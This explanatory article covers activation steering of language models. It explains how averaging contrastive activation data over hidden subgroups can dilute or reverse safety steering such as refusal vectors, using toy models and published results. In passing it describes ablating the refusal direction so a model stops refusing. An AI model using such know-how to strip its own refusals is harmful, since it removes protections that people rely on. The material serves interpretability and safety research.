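# Hidden Subgroups in Contrastive Activation Data and Their Effect on Safety Steering

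## What is contrastive activation data, and how could it hide several groups?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A researcher records the numbers the model computes internally on examples of some behaviour, records them again on examples of the opposite, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's internal state makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes it less likely. Researchers have used this method to make models more or less likely to refuse requests, invent facts, or tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy.

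Contrastive activation data are the examples and the numbers recorded on them. Averaging treats the data as one homogeneous set, but a model might handle some of the examples differently from the rest, and the average would not show the difference.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open Meta model used in much of the early steering work, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

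Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

where attention carries information between tokens and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. The running total is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add one more term to it, and every later layer will take the altered total as its input.

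### Contrastive activation addition on one example

The standard method comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). One question in its refusal dataset asks how to plagiarise an essay without plagiarism checkers detecting it. Option A offers a tip about rewording sentences, while option B declines and recommends original work or proper citation.

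1. Make two copies of the question with its options. End one with the letter B, the refusal, and the other with the letter A, the answer. These two texts are a contrastive pair, and they differ by a single token.
2. Run the model on both and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in Llama 2 7B Chat.
3. Subtract the activation for the answered copy from the activation for the refused copy. This is the activation difference for the pair.
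4. Repeat for every pair (408 of them for refusal) and average.

With N pairs, and with h⁺ and h⁻ for the activations of the positive and negative member of each, the pooled vector is

v = (1/N) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv at the chosen layer for every token after the user's prompt. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. On 50 held-out multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the refusing option an average probability of 0.74 without steering, 0.89 with α = 1 and 0.42 with α = −1. But when GPT-4 graded free-form answers for refusal on a ten-point scale, the average stayed at about 4.6 with the same multipliers.

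*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracted the activations of just two prompts, one standing for a property such as love and the other for its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues instead use hundreds of varied pairs, arguing that averaging over them removes noise. Averaging does remove noise, such as incidental differences in wording, but if a tenth of the pairs share a direction of their own, it shrinks that direction too.

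The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so a pooled vector does not depend on how examples are paired and can be built from two unpaired sets. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using activations from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded at the tokens that follow the instruction. But unpaired data contain no activation difference for any single example, so we cannot check whether the differences agree. The two sets also differ in more than harmfulness. If most harmful instructions concern computers and most harmless ones concern cooking, part of the vector will encode the subject matter. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests for this by planting a topic direction in the data and measuring how closely the steering vector aligns with it.

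### Ablation and cosine similarity

Ablation is the other common intervention. Where addition pushes every activation by the same amount, ablation removes whatever an activation already has along a direction. With r for the direction, scaled to length one, the rule is

h′ = h − (h · r) r

If activations had only two numbers and r were (1, 0), ablation would turn both (3, 4) and (−1, 4) into (0, 4). Adding r would instead give (4, 4) and (0, 4), which are as far apart as before. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token, but add at only one layer. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour, while addition tests whether it is sufficient to produce it, and the two tests can give different results.

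Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 indicates substantial similarity, although the vectors still differ considerably, with an angle of 60 degrees between them.

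### One concept, one direction, in every context

A pooled vector is a sensible summary if the behaviour corresponds to the same direction wherever it occurs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls this property universality and illustrates it with word vectors, where "actor" minus "actress" points roughly the same way as "husband" minus "wife". These differences must share a direction but can vary in length. Universality is a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues consider that hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

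Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector, h⁺ = h⁻ + v*. Averaging the differences between pairs then recovers v* exactly. They also prove that, for any set of pairs, the pooled vector is the single vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. This average is the sum of the spread of the individual differences around their mean and the squared distance from v to that mean. The pooled vector equals the mean, which makes the second term zero, but no choice of v changes the spread.

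The theorem holds for any data, including data made of two groups with nothing in common. "Optimal" means the best that one vector can do, which may be poor, and Im and Li note that the theorem does not guarantee anything for an individual example. *IDEEA* (2026), which proposes choosing a direction for each input, says that in practice a single vector over-corrects some inputs and under-corrects others.

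Some contrastive datasets combine different kinds of examples, which is a reason to suspect that their activations form several groups. The hallucination dataset of Panickssery and colleagues combines questions that contain a false premise with sound questions to which the model might invent an answer. Their sycophancy dataset merges two earlier ones, about natural language processing and about political types. Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups. Makarov (2026) points out in *One Vector or Many?* that if these occupy different regions of activation space, a single vector shifts them all in the same way, but did not check whether such regions exist. Studies often omit this check, although a behaviour's activations may not divide into the same kinds that people recognise.

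### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The data contain hidden groups" can mean any of the following.

1. **Activations cluster.** The recorded activations form clumps, perhaps only because the requests are about different topics.
2. **Activation differences diverge.** The step from answered to refused points one way in some examples and another way in others.
3. **Mechanisms differ.** Different internal computations cause the behaviour in different contexts.

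In a toy model, an activation has three numbers. The first encodes the topic and is 5 for requests about hacking and −5 for requests about drugs. The other two are zero for answered requests. A refused hacking request has the activation (5, 2, 0), so the difference between refused and answered hacking requests is always (0, 2, 0). The activations for refused drug requests can vary, as can what the later layers do with the activation. The model refuses when the relevant quantity rises by 2.

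| Case | Drug difference | What later layers use to decide on refusal | Rise produced by the pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters only | (0, 2, 0) | the second number | 2 on both topics |
| Diverging differences, one mechanism | (0, 0, 2) | the sum of the second and third numbers | 2 on both topics |
| Diverging differences, two mechanisms | (0, 0, 2) | the second number for hacking, the third for drugs | 1 on both topics |

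In the top row, a clustering algorithm would split the activations into hacking and drugs, because the topics lie 10 apart and refusal moves an activation by only 2. This split doesn't help with steering, because the difference is the same for both topics and the pooled vector (0, 2, 0) is right for every request.

In the middle row, the two group vectors, each the average difference within one topic, are perpendicular (their cosine is 0). But the later layers use only a sum, so each vector causes refusal on both topics. The pooled vector, (0, 1, 1), is the average of the two and causes refusal just as effectively.

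The bottom row has exactly the same activations as the middle one, so no analysis of the recorded data could tell these two models apart. An intervention could distinguish them by adding the hacking vector to a drug request and checking whether the model refuses. In the bottom row, the model does not refuse, and the pooled vector gives each topic half the shift it needs.

Something similar happens in real data. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations in their datasets always separate by answer letter, whatever the behaviour. Separation by behaviour appears only about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal it appears quite suddenly, at layer 10. When B is the refusing option, the difference between the paired activations contains refusal plus "B rather than A". When A is the refusing option, it contains refusal plus "A rather than B". If the letter's contribution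 is as long as the behaviour's and perpendicular to it, the two sets of differences are at right angles. Balancing the letters cancels the letter's contribution in the average, but clustering the individual differences may still produce two clean groups that reflect the multiple-choice format.

Different steering directions can also act through the same mechanism. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, derived refusal vectors by three methods, including the difference of means, and traced which connections between model components carried each vector's effect. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A set found with one vector reproduced most of the effect of another, while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%. A low cosine therefore does not imply a separate mechanism.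 The result is weaker evidence about groups, because the vectors differed in training method and not in the kind of request. The tracing also began at the layer where steering takes place, so it cannot show whether different earlier computations lead to refusal in different contexts.

Braun reports a similar result for behaviour, with seven ways of phrasing the training prompts giving vectors with distinct directions and similar overall performance. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, varied the kind of request. Across 11 sets of refusals and other non-compliance, cosines between the vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and adding any of the vectors raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion. That result alone looks like the middle row of the table, but when they ablated the direction derived from safety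 refusals, the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the time on categories such as incomplete or unsupported requests, so something else was contributing to those refusals.

Successful steering does not identify a mechanism. Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. They warn that an added vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

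### Why an average score is not enough for safety

Whether the groups are real matters most where a mistake could cause serious harm. Suppose a developer tests a refusal vector on 1,000 harmful requests, 900 of a common kind and 100 of a rare kind, and the model refuses 70% of each before steering. With the vector, it refuses 95% of the common kind and 40% of the rare kind. The overall refusal rate rises from 70% to 89.5%, so the developer reports that the model is safer, although it has become much less safe on the rare kind.

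Such an average weights each kind of example by how many were collected, regardless of how much harm that kind could do. People who want a harmful answer will keep using whatever works rather than spread their attempts in proportion to a test set. Averages can also hide over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model with a low overall rate can still refuse nearly everyone who asks about, say, medication doses.

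Early evaluations would have missed this because, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, they mostly looked at aggregate behaviour. When Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured inputs one at a time, they found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some of them. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering at all. They suggest that the datasets for these behaviours may have been too small or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviours as directions, or that the dataset's makers may have regarded as one behaviour what the model represents as several.

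## When does averaging over groups give a bad vector?

When a dataset contains several groups, the pooled vector averages the groups' vectors. How much this harms steering depends on the angles between those vectors, their lengths, and the number of examples in each group. The pooled vector is sometimes only weak, but it can also steer one group in the wrong direction. Some datasets also look like a mixture of groups when they contain only one.

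### The pooled vector as a weighted sum

Suppose N pairs fall into K groups, with n_k pairs in group k. The share of the group is p_k = n_k / N, and its group vector v_k is the average of its activation differences. The differences in group k add up to n_k v_k, so summing over the groups and dividing by N gives

v = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_K v_K

This equation holds for any division of the data, including a random one, so we can't use it to tell whether the groups are real. Makarov proves a version of it for clusters of unpaired activations.

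Let u_j be the vector of group j scaled to length one. The push that group j receives along its own direction is the projection

v · u_j = p_j ‖v_j‖ + Σ (over the other groups k) p_k ‖v_k‖ cos(v_k, v_j)

Group j's own vector would shift its activations by ‖v_j‖. The pooled vector shifts them by only a fraction of that along the same direction, plus or minus the other groups' contributions.

Treating this push as a change in behaviour assumes that, in each group, the behaviour responds along that group's own vector, in proportion to the push. The next two cases rely on this assumption.

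### Dilution

If four groups of equal size have group vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the pooled vector is the average of the four, and its length is √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5. Its projection on each group vector is 0.25, so its cosine with each is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. With K such groups, the length and the cosine are both 1/√K, and the projection is 1/K.

Every group moves in the right direction, but only a quarter as far as its own vector would move it. A multiplier of α = 4 restores the full distance, but the added vector then has length 2. For any one request, a component of length √3 ≈ 1.73 lies along the other three groups' directions, which that request does not need. Braun notes that high steering strengths can degrade the text, which limits how much dilution a larger multiplier can correct.

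When the groups differ in size, averaging weakens the vector's effect mostly on the smaller group. If two perpendicular groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the pooled vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the common group's vector and 0.11 with the rare group's, so the rare group gets only about a tenth of the push it needs.

Word vectors are an early example of the shrinkage. *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization* (2022) compared the shifts from singular nouns to their plurals. The average shift was shorter than every individual shift in it. Adding the average to a singular noun's vector barely moved that vector, which stayed far from the actual plural.

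### Reversal

Now suppose a common group makes up 70% of the data and a rare group 30%. Both group vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 120 degrees (cosine −0.5).

- Push on the common group: 0.7 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55
- Push on the rare group: 0.3 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05

Steering moves the rare group slightly away from the intended behaviour. Increasing the multiplier α could correct dilution, but it makes this problem worse, because doubling α also doubles the push in the wrong direction.

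In general, reversal occurs for group j when the other groups' combined contribution in the direction opposite v_j exceeds the group's own contribution, p_j ‖v_j‖. For two group vectors of equal length, this happens to the rare group when their cosine is below −(rare share / common share). The table keeps the cosine at −0.5 and varies the shares.

| Common / rare share | Push on common group | Push on rare group | Reversal if the cosine is below |
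|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | impossible |
| 70% / 30% | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.43 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.85 | −0.35 | −0.11 |

Collecting more examples of the common kind makes the averaged vector worse for the rare kind. The length of a group's vector affects the average in the same way as the group's share of the data. If two groups have equal shares but one group's vector is twice as long, the average has a negative dot product with the shorter vector whenever the cosine between the two is below −0.5.

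None of this is visible in an average score. When the group vectors have length 1, the share-weighted average of the pushes equals the squared length of the pooled vector, which in the 70/30 example is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × (−0.05) = 0.37. A squared length cannot be negative, so under the assumption above, a test set with the same mix as the training data will never show average harm, however badly the rare group does.

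Im and Li's theorem about average squared distance does not guarantee a good result for the rare group either. Suppose all the differences within each group are identical. Without steering, every negative activation is at a squared distance of 1 from its positive partner. With the pooled vector, the squared distance falls to 0.27 in the common group but rises to 1.47 in the rare one, which is worse than no steering. The average, 0.63, is still the lowest any single vector can achieve.

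### When a negative projection does no harm

One real dataset shows how the assumption that each group responds along its own vector can fail. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) used about 700 pairs for each of six persona traits in *TopoSteer*, a method for choosing the layer at which to steer. One member of each pair ended in "Yes" and the other in "No". The activation differences formed two clumps of 350, with the same members at all 32 layers. "Yes" matched the trait in one clump, and "No" matched it in the other.

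As with the answer letters A and B, each difference consists of a behaviour part b plus or minus an answer-word part t. Suppose b has length 0.5 and t is perpendicular to it with length 0.87. The two group vectors, b + t and b − t, then have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, as in the reversal example. At shares of 70% and 30%, the pooled vector is b + 0.4t, and its projection on b − t is again −0.05. But if the behaviour depends only on b, the pooled vector steers both groups by the full amount they need and harms neither.

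A researcher can distinguish this case from a true reversal only by steering each group, as with the two mechanisms in the earlier toy model. Nguyen and colleagues found two clumps of equal size, so t cancels when the clumps are averaged. If the clumps were unequal in size, part of t would remain.

### Noise

Activation differences can also have low cosine similarity when there is only one group. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and independent random noise of length 2. In thousands of dimensions, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to the shared vector and to one another. The squared length of each difference is then about 1 + 4 = 5, and the dot product of two differences is about 1, so their cosine similarity is about 1/5 = 0.2.

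Examples can have a strong direction in common even when the cosines between them are only 0.2. Averaging 400 pairs shrinks the noise from 2 to 2/√400 = 0.1, so the pooled vector has a cosine of 0.995 with the shared direction and is close to ideal for every example.

Five perpendicular groups of equal size, with no noise at all, produce the same summary statistics:

| | One group with noise | Five groups without noise |
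|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between two differences | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Directional agreement (average cosine with the pooled vector) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Length of a single difference relative to the pooled vector | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Push from the pooled vector, relative to the push needed | 1 | 0.2 |

The individual cosines do differ. With noise they are all near 0.2, while with five groups a fifth of them are 1 and the rest are 0. Real groups would also be noisy, which would make the difference less clear.

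This ambiguity affects how to read Braun's results for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 behaviour datasets. Where directional agreement was low, steering had smaller effects and more often shifted behaviour the wrong way, and individual difference vectors were long relative to the pooled vector. Braun concludes that one direction approximates these behaviours poorly. That may be right, but neither directional agreement nor relative length shows whether the cause is several groups, one weak signal in a lot of noise, or a representation that curves gradually.

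Checking whether the vector is stable doesn't help either, because an average of five unrelated directions can also be stable. Braun found that, in most datasets, vectors from 100 random pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. In both columns of the table, 100 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.98 with the pooled vector from an unlimited sample.

High agreement can be misleading too. Braun also built vectors from prompts that began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and had no answer appended. With these prompts, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets, but the vectors steered no better overall. A likely reason is that the instructions add the same component to every difference. In the noise example, adding a common component of length 2, unrelated to the behaviour, would raise the cosine between differences from 0.2 to about 0.56.

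Comparing group vectors instead of single differences removes most of the noise. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for what remains. Take n positive and n negative activations, split each set in half, and compute a difference of means from each half. The expected cosine between the two vectors is approximately

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here d is the number of dimensions, and ρ is the distance between the two class means divided by the standard deviation in a single dimension. For 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, agreement between the halves ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across layers.

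For the separation at the worst of those layers, the formula gives an expected cosine as low as 0.5 only when n is about six. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between kinds of refusal, unless some of their sets were tiny or much less well separated than harmful and harmless prompts.

Two estimates of the same direction can differ because they come from different speakers, as well as because of random sampling. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examined emotions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. The direction for anger built from five speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the direction for anger built from the other five, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. These values are so close that the 0.60 is weak evidence that anger and surprise have different directions. Sadness was distinct,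 since its cosine with itself across speakers was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion.

More recordings of the same five speakers would not remove differences between speakers. For refusal, an equivalent comparison would be to build two vectors for one kind of refusal, each from a separately written set of prompts, and use the cosine between them as the standard for judging vectors for other kinds.

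Running a clustering algorithm does not show whether the subgroups are real. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, point out that such an algorithm will divide even a homogeneous population and can create large apparent differences between the parts. Needless splitting also makes the vectors less accurate. In the noise example, a pooled vector from 40 pairs has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, while four vectors from ten pairs each have cosines of only about 0.85, even when the pairs are divided at random.

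### Unequal mixing

Lastly, unpaired data can give a bad vector when the positive and negative examples contain different proportions of some topic, even if the model handles all the groups the same way.

Suppose topic A makes up 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, with topic B making up the rest. Write m_A and m_B for the average contribution of each topic to an activation, and b for the behaviour direction, which is the same on both topics. The difference of means is

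v = b + (0.8 m_A + 0.2 m_B) − (0.2 m_A + 0.8 m_B) = b + 0.6 (m_A − m_B)

The vector gains 0.6 times the difference between the topics. This term is systematic, so more data will not shrink it. If both members of each pair concern the same topic, the topic's contribution cancels in every subtraction. Balancing the topics across the two sets also removes the term from the average.

The extra term can be much larger than the behaviour's own contribution. In the earlier toy model, an activation's first number is 5 for hacking and −5 for drugs, and refusal raises the second number from 0 to 2. If hacking makes up 80% of the refused requests and 20% of the answered ones, the difference of means is (6, 2, 0) instead of (0, 2, 0). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the topic direction and only 0.32 with the refusal direction.

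Adding this vector to the activation for a drug request that the model answered turns (−5, 0, 0) into (1, 2, 0). The second number rises by exactly the right amount, so the model refuses, and a test that measures only refusal would miss the problem. But the activation now encodes something closer to hacking than to drugs, which could distort what the model writes next.

Ablation along the same vector goes wrong in a different way:

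- A refused hacking request changes from (5, 2, 0) to (−0.1, 0.3, 0), which removes most of the refusal.
- A refused drug request changes from (−5, 2, 0) to (−1.1, 3.3, 0), which makes the refusal stronger.

The toy model has only one refusal mechanism, and its refusal direction is identical on both topics, yet ablation suppresses refusal on one topic and strengthens it on the other. A researcher might mistake this for evidence of two mechanisms. Researchers therefore need to check that the positive and negative sets contain the same mix of topics before they take uneven ablation results as evidence of groups.

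The imbalance can also come from the model's mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses vectors built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When the failures are concentrated in one class, the vector approximates the average for "follows" minus the average for "contradicts". Adding it can push the model towards a label instead of improving its reasoning. Using the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) instead of the mean led to the same problem. One remedy the paper lists is to balance successes and failures within each class.

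### A test with a planted topic

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* deliberately created the imbalance in an experiment with ten concepts from AxBench. In this benchmark, a steered model has to work a given concept, such as fishing, into its answers to unrelated instructions. The researchers clustered the instructions' activations into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

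Their basic steering vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the mean of the averages for all concepts, which is closely related to the pooled vector. They also tested two corrections. The first, an "oracle", used the topic labels to find the planted direction and remove it from the vector. The second, their own method CCS, used no topic labels and kept only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which the target concept's activations vary strongly and those of the other concepts do not. A language model graded the answers for use of the concept, relevance and fluency, and combined the grades into a score from 0 to 2.

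| Training data | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | Basic | 0.565 |
| 90% one topic | Basic | 0.306 |
| 90% one topic | Planted direction deleted | 0.583 |
| 90% one topic | CCS | 0.543 |

The skew lowered the basic vector's score by 46%. Its cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849, so the component perpendicular to the topic had only 53% of the vector's length. The CCS vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and kept 88% of its score on the natural mix.

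The oracle result is the most informative because the test used the same skewed data and changed only one component of the vector. Deleting that component reversed the whole loss, which rules out the narrower range of examples as the main cause. However, the skew was extreme, and the test covered ten writing concepts but no safety behaviours such as refusal. Deleting a topic direction also cannot fix a true reversal, where the directions that produce the behaviour conflict with each other.

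## Does the same vector help some inputs and harm others?

Tan and colleagues tested inputs one at a time and found that the same vector helps on some multiple-choice questions and hurts on others. This might be because the questions fall into groups that need different vectors, because the format of the answer options interferes, or because the effect depends on the activation the vector is added to. Most published results fit more than one of these explanations.

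### Slopes for single questions

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Nearly all the datasets come from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 questions for each of over 100 traits. The traits include religious beliefs, an interest in music, power-seeking and acceptance of changes to the model's own goals. Tan and colleagues built each vector from 40% of a dataset and tested it on a separate 50%.

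A model assigns every possible next token a score, its logit. Each question has two options, and the study measures the logit difference

m = logit(option showing the trait) − logit(other option)

Tan and colleagues measured m at seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the steerability. If the slope is 2, raising the multiplier by 1 adds 2 to m, which multiplies the odds of the trait's option against the other by about 7.4. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

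The slopes varied widely in every dataset. They formed a single hump for questions about accepting a neutral change to the model's goals, which was one of the easiest traits to steer. Datasets where steering worked poorly more often had two clusters of slopes, one on each side of the median, as in one dataset about short-sighted planning. In some datasets one of the clusters lay below zero, and in several, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. A second search over layers on the worst datasets led to the same layer almost every time, so a badly chosen layer does not explain these results.

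A dataset with two real groups could produce two clusters. But Tan and colleagues suggest that a dataset may contain several behaviours only as an explanation for why some datasets hardly respond to steering, and they leave testing this to later work.

A high share of anti-steerable inputs is weaker evidence of hidden subgroups than two clusters would be. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection. They counted an input as anti-steerable if a multiplier of 1 lowered m at all. About a third of inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even in the six most steerable datasets, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the form of the training prompts.

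Such numbers can arise without distinct groups. If the effects follow a single normal distribution with a mean 0.43 standard deviations above zero, the effect will be negative for a third of the inputs, and if the average effect is zero, it will be negative for half. The count also includes inputs whose m fell only trivially and inputs on which the model's answer stayed the same.

### The answer format

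Tan and colleagues randomised whether the trait's option was A or B and, in datasets with yes-or-no answers, whether "Yes" or "No" showed the trait. The vectors still worked better when the trait's option had a particular letter or word. Steering usually worked better when "Yes" showed the trait than when "No" did. The vectors worked better with B in a dataset about accepting neutral goal changes, but with A in one about the model's awareness of being a language model. These factors explained much of the variance in the slopes in some datasets, while in others most of the variance remained unexplained.

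This differs from language models' familiar tendency to pick an option because of its position, which adds the same amount to m at every multiplier and so moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the vector itself pushes the model towards a letter. Suppose that raising the multiplier by 1 raises m by 1 because of what the options mean, and also raises logit(A) − logit(B) by f, whatever the options mean.

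| | f = 0.5 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope when A shows the trait | 1.5 | 3 |
| Slope when B shows the trait | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average slope | 1 | 1 |
| Share of anti-steerable questions | 0% | 50% |

When f = 2, the slopes form two clusters. Half of the questions are anti-steerable, and their slopes form the cluster below zero. The content of the options still has the same effect on every question.

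One possible reason balanced data could produce such a vector is that Tan and colleagues recorded the activations at the answer letter but added the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had chosen a letter. Balancing makes the letters cancel in the recorded activations, but the vector could still affect the choice of letter one step earlier.

The cause of a reversal matters for safety. A reversal caused by answer letters might disappear in normal use, because a chatbot's ordinary replies don't contain them, but one caused by groups or by the starting activation could persist.

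### Directional agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the training activations that predict whether a vector will work. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Directional agreement was higher in the six most steerable datasets (average cosine 0.48) than in the six least steerable (0.19). Across all 36 datasets, directional agreement had a rank correlation (which compares only the order of the datasets) of 0.76 with the average effect of steering and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable inputs.

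The other predictor was the separation of positive and negative activations. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two class means and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected values and σ₊² and σ₋² their variances. For accepting neutral goal changes, the projections formed two narrow peaks with no overlap. For agreement with average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average well-being, they overlapped heavily. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. But d′ and directional agreement also correlate with each other, at 0.71, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence.

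*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) makes a similar comparison on six newer models and 38 datasets, 12 of them about truthfulness or safety. Its measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the pooled vector divided by the total variance within the positive and negative activations. The table gives Pearson correlations with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer.

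| Measure | Range over six models | All models, controlling for layer | All models, controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Intrinsic dimension estimates the number of independent ways the differences vary. The estimator uses only each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, so it mostly measures variation within a group and does not count the groups. Its weak correlation is therefore weak evidence against groups.

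The successful predictors do not identify a cause either. In the earlier case, each difference is a behaviour part plus or minus a perpendicular letter part. With balanced letters, the pooled vector is the behaviour part alone. Directional agreement is then 0.48 if the letter part is 1.8 times as long as the behaviour part, and 0.19 if it is 5.2 times as long. The letters alone could therefore produce the whole range that Braun and colleagues found, and so could noise. Braun treats the answer-format bias as one instance of a more general problem, in which the differences point in different directions for any reason. This describes the geometry, but the cause could still be either how the model handles the behaviour or how the questionnaire is laid out.

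Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial data with a known true direction. Separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the pooled vector and that direction. This suggests that separation predicts steerability because it reflects how well averaging recovers the true direction. However, the data had only one true direction, so the experiment could not show what happens with two.

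All the correlations with steerability are across datasets or layers, not individual inputs, so they do not show that steering harms the inputs whose activation differences point away from the pooled vector.

Inconsistent magnitude seems to explain little. A single vector would overshoot on some inputs and undershoot on others if they needed pushes of different lengths. But Braun found that the lengths of the activation differences had roughly one peak in every dataset, and that their spread relative to the average length was about the same for easy and hard traits. Braun concludes that distributions with several peaks don't cause unreliable steering. That is fair for lengths, but groups can differ in direction and still have equal lengths. In the letter example, the two kinds of difference have exactly the same length.

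Braun's other finding about length is that the differences are long relative to the pooled vector where steering is poor. This adds little to the result on directional agreement, because if all the differences in a dataset have the same length, the ratio of that length to the pooled vector's length is exactly 1 divided by the agreement. Agreements of 0.48 and 0.19 would give ratios of 2.1 and 5.3, and Braun measured about 2 and over 4.

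Braun also found that in a poorly steerable dataset, positive and negative activations overlapped along the pooled vector, but linear classifiers separated them almost completely along other directions. However, Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and then projected the same activations onto those directions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two classes, even if the labels are random, so this result doesn't show that the model represents the trait clearly in a direction that averaging misses.

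### The starting activation

For a small multiplier α, steering changes the logit difference on input x by approximately

Δm ≈ α g(x) · v

Here g(x) is the gradient, a vector of the rates at which m rises with each number in the activation, measured at the activation x produces. The input is anti-steerable when g(x) · v is negative. Since v is the same for every input, the sign can differ between inputs only because g(x) differs. A separate mechanism for some requests would change g(x). Swapping the letters would also change it, because a push towards A would then count against the trait. But g(x) can also vary within a group that shares one mechanism, because the later layers are not linear.

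Suppose m rises as an activation moves along some direction, peaks at position 2 and then falls. If steering moves every activation forward by 2, it helps an input that starts at 0, because it moves it to the peak, but harms an input that starts at 2, because it moves it from the peak to 4.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) describes a more specific way the starting point could matter. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few feature directions, with weights that cannot be negative. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was strongly active on prompts ending in a refusal to accept changes, but not on those ending in acceptance. The steering vector for accepting changes therefore has a negative component along this feature. Another feature, which has a cosine of −0.82 with the first and so points almost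 the opposite way, was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

Adding the vector turns the refusal feature down if it is active. If the feature is already at zero, it cannot go lower, and the vector may activate the opposite feature instead. The two features could affect the model's behaviour differently.

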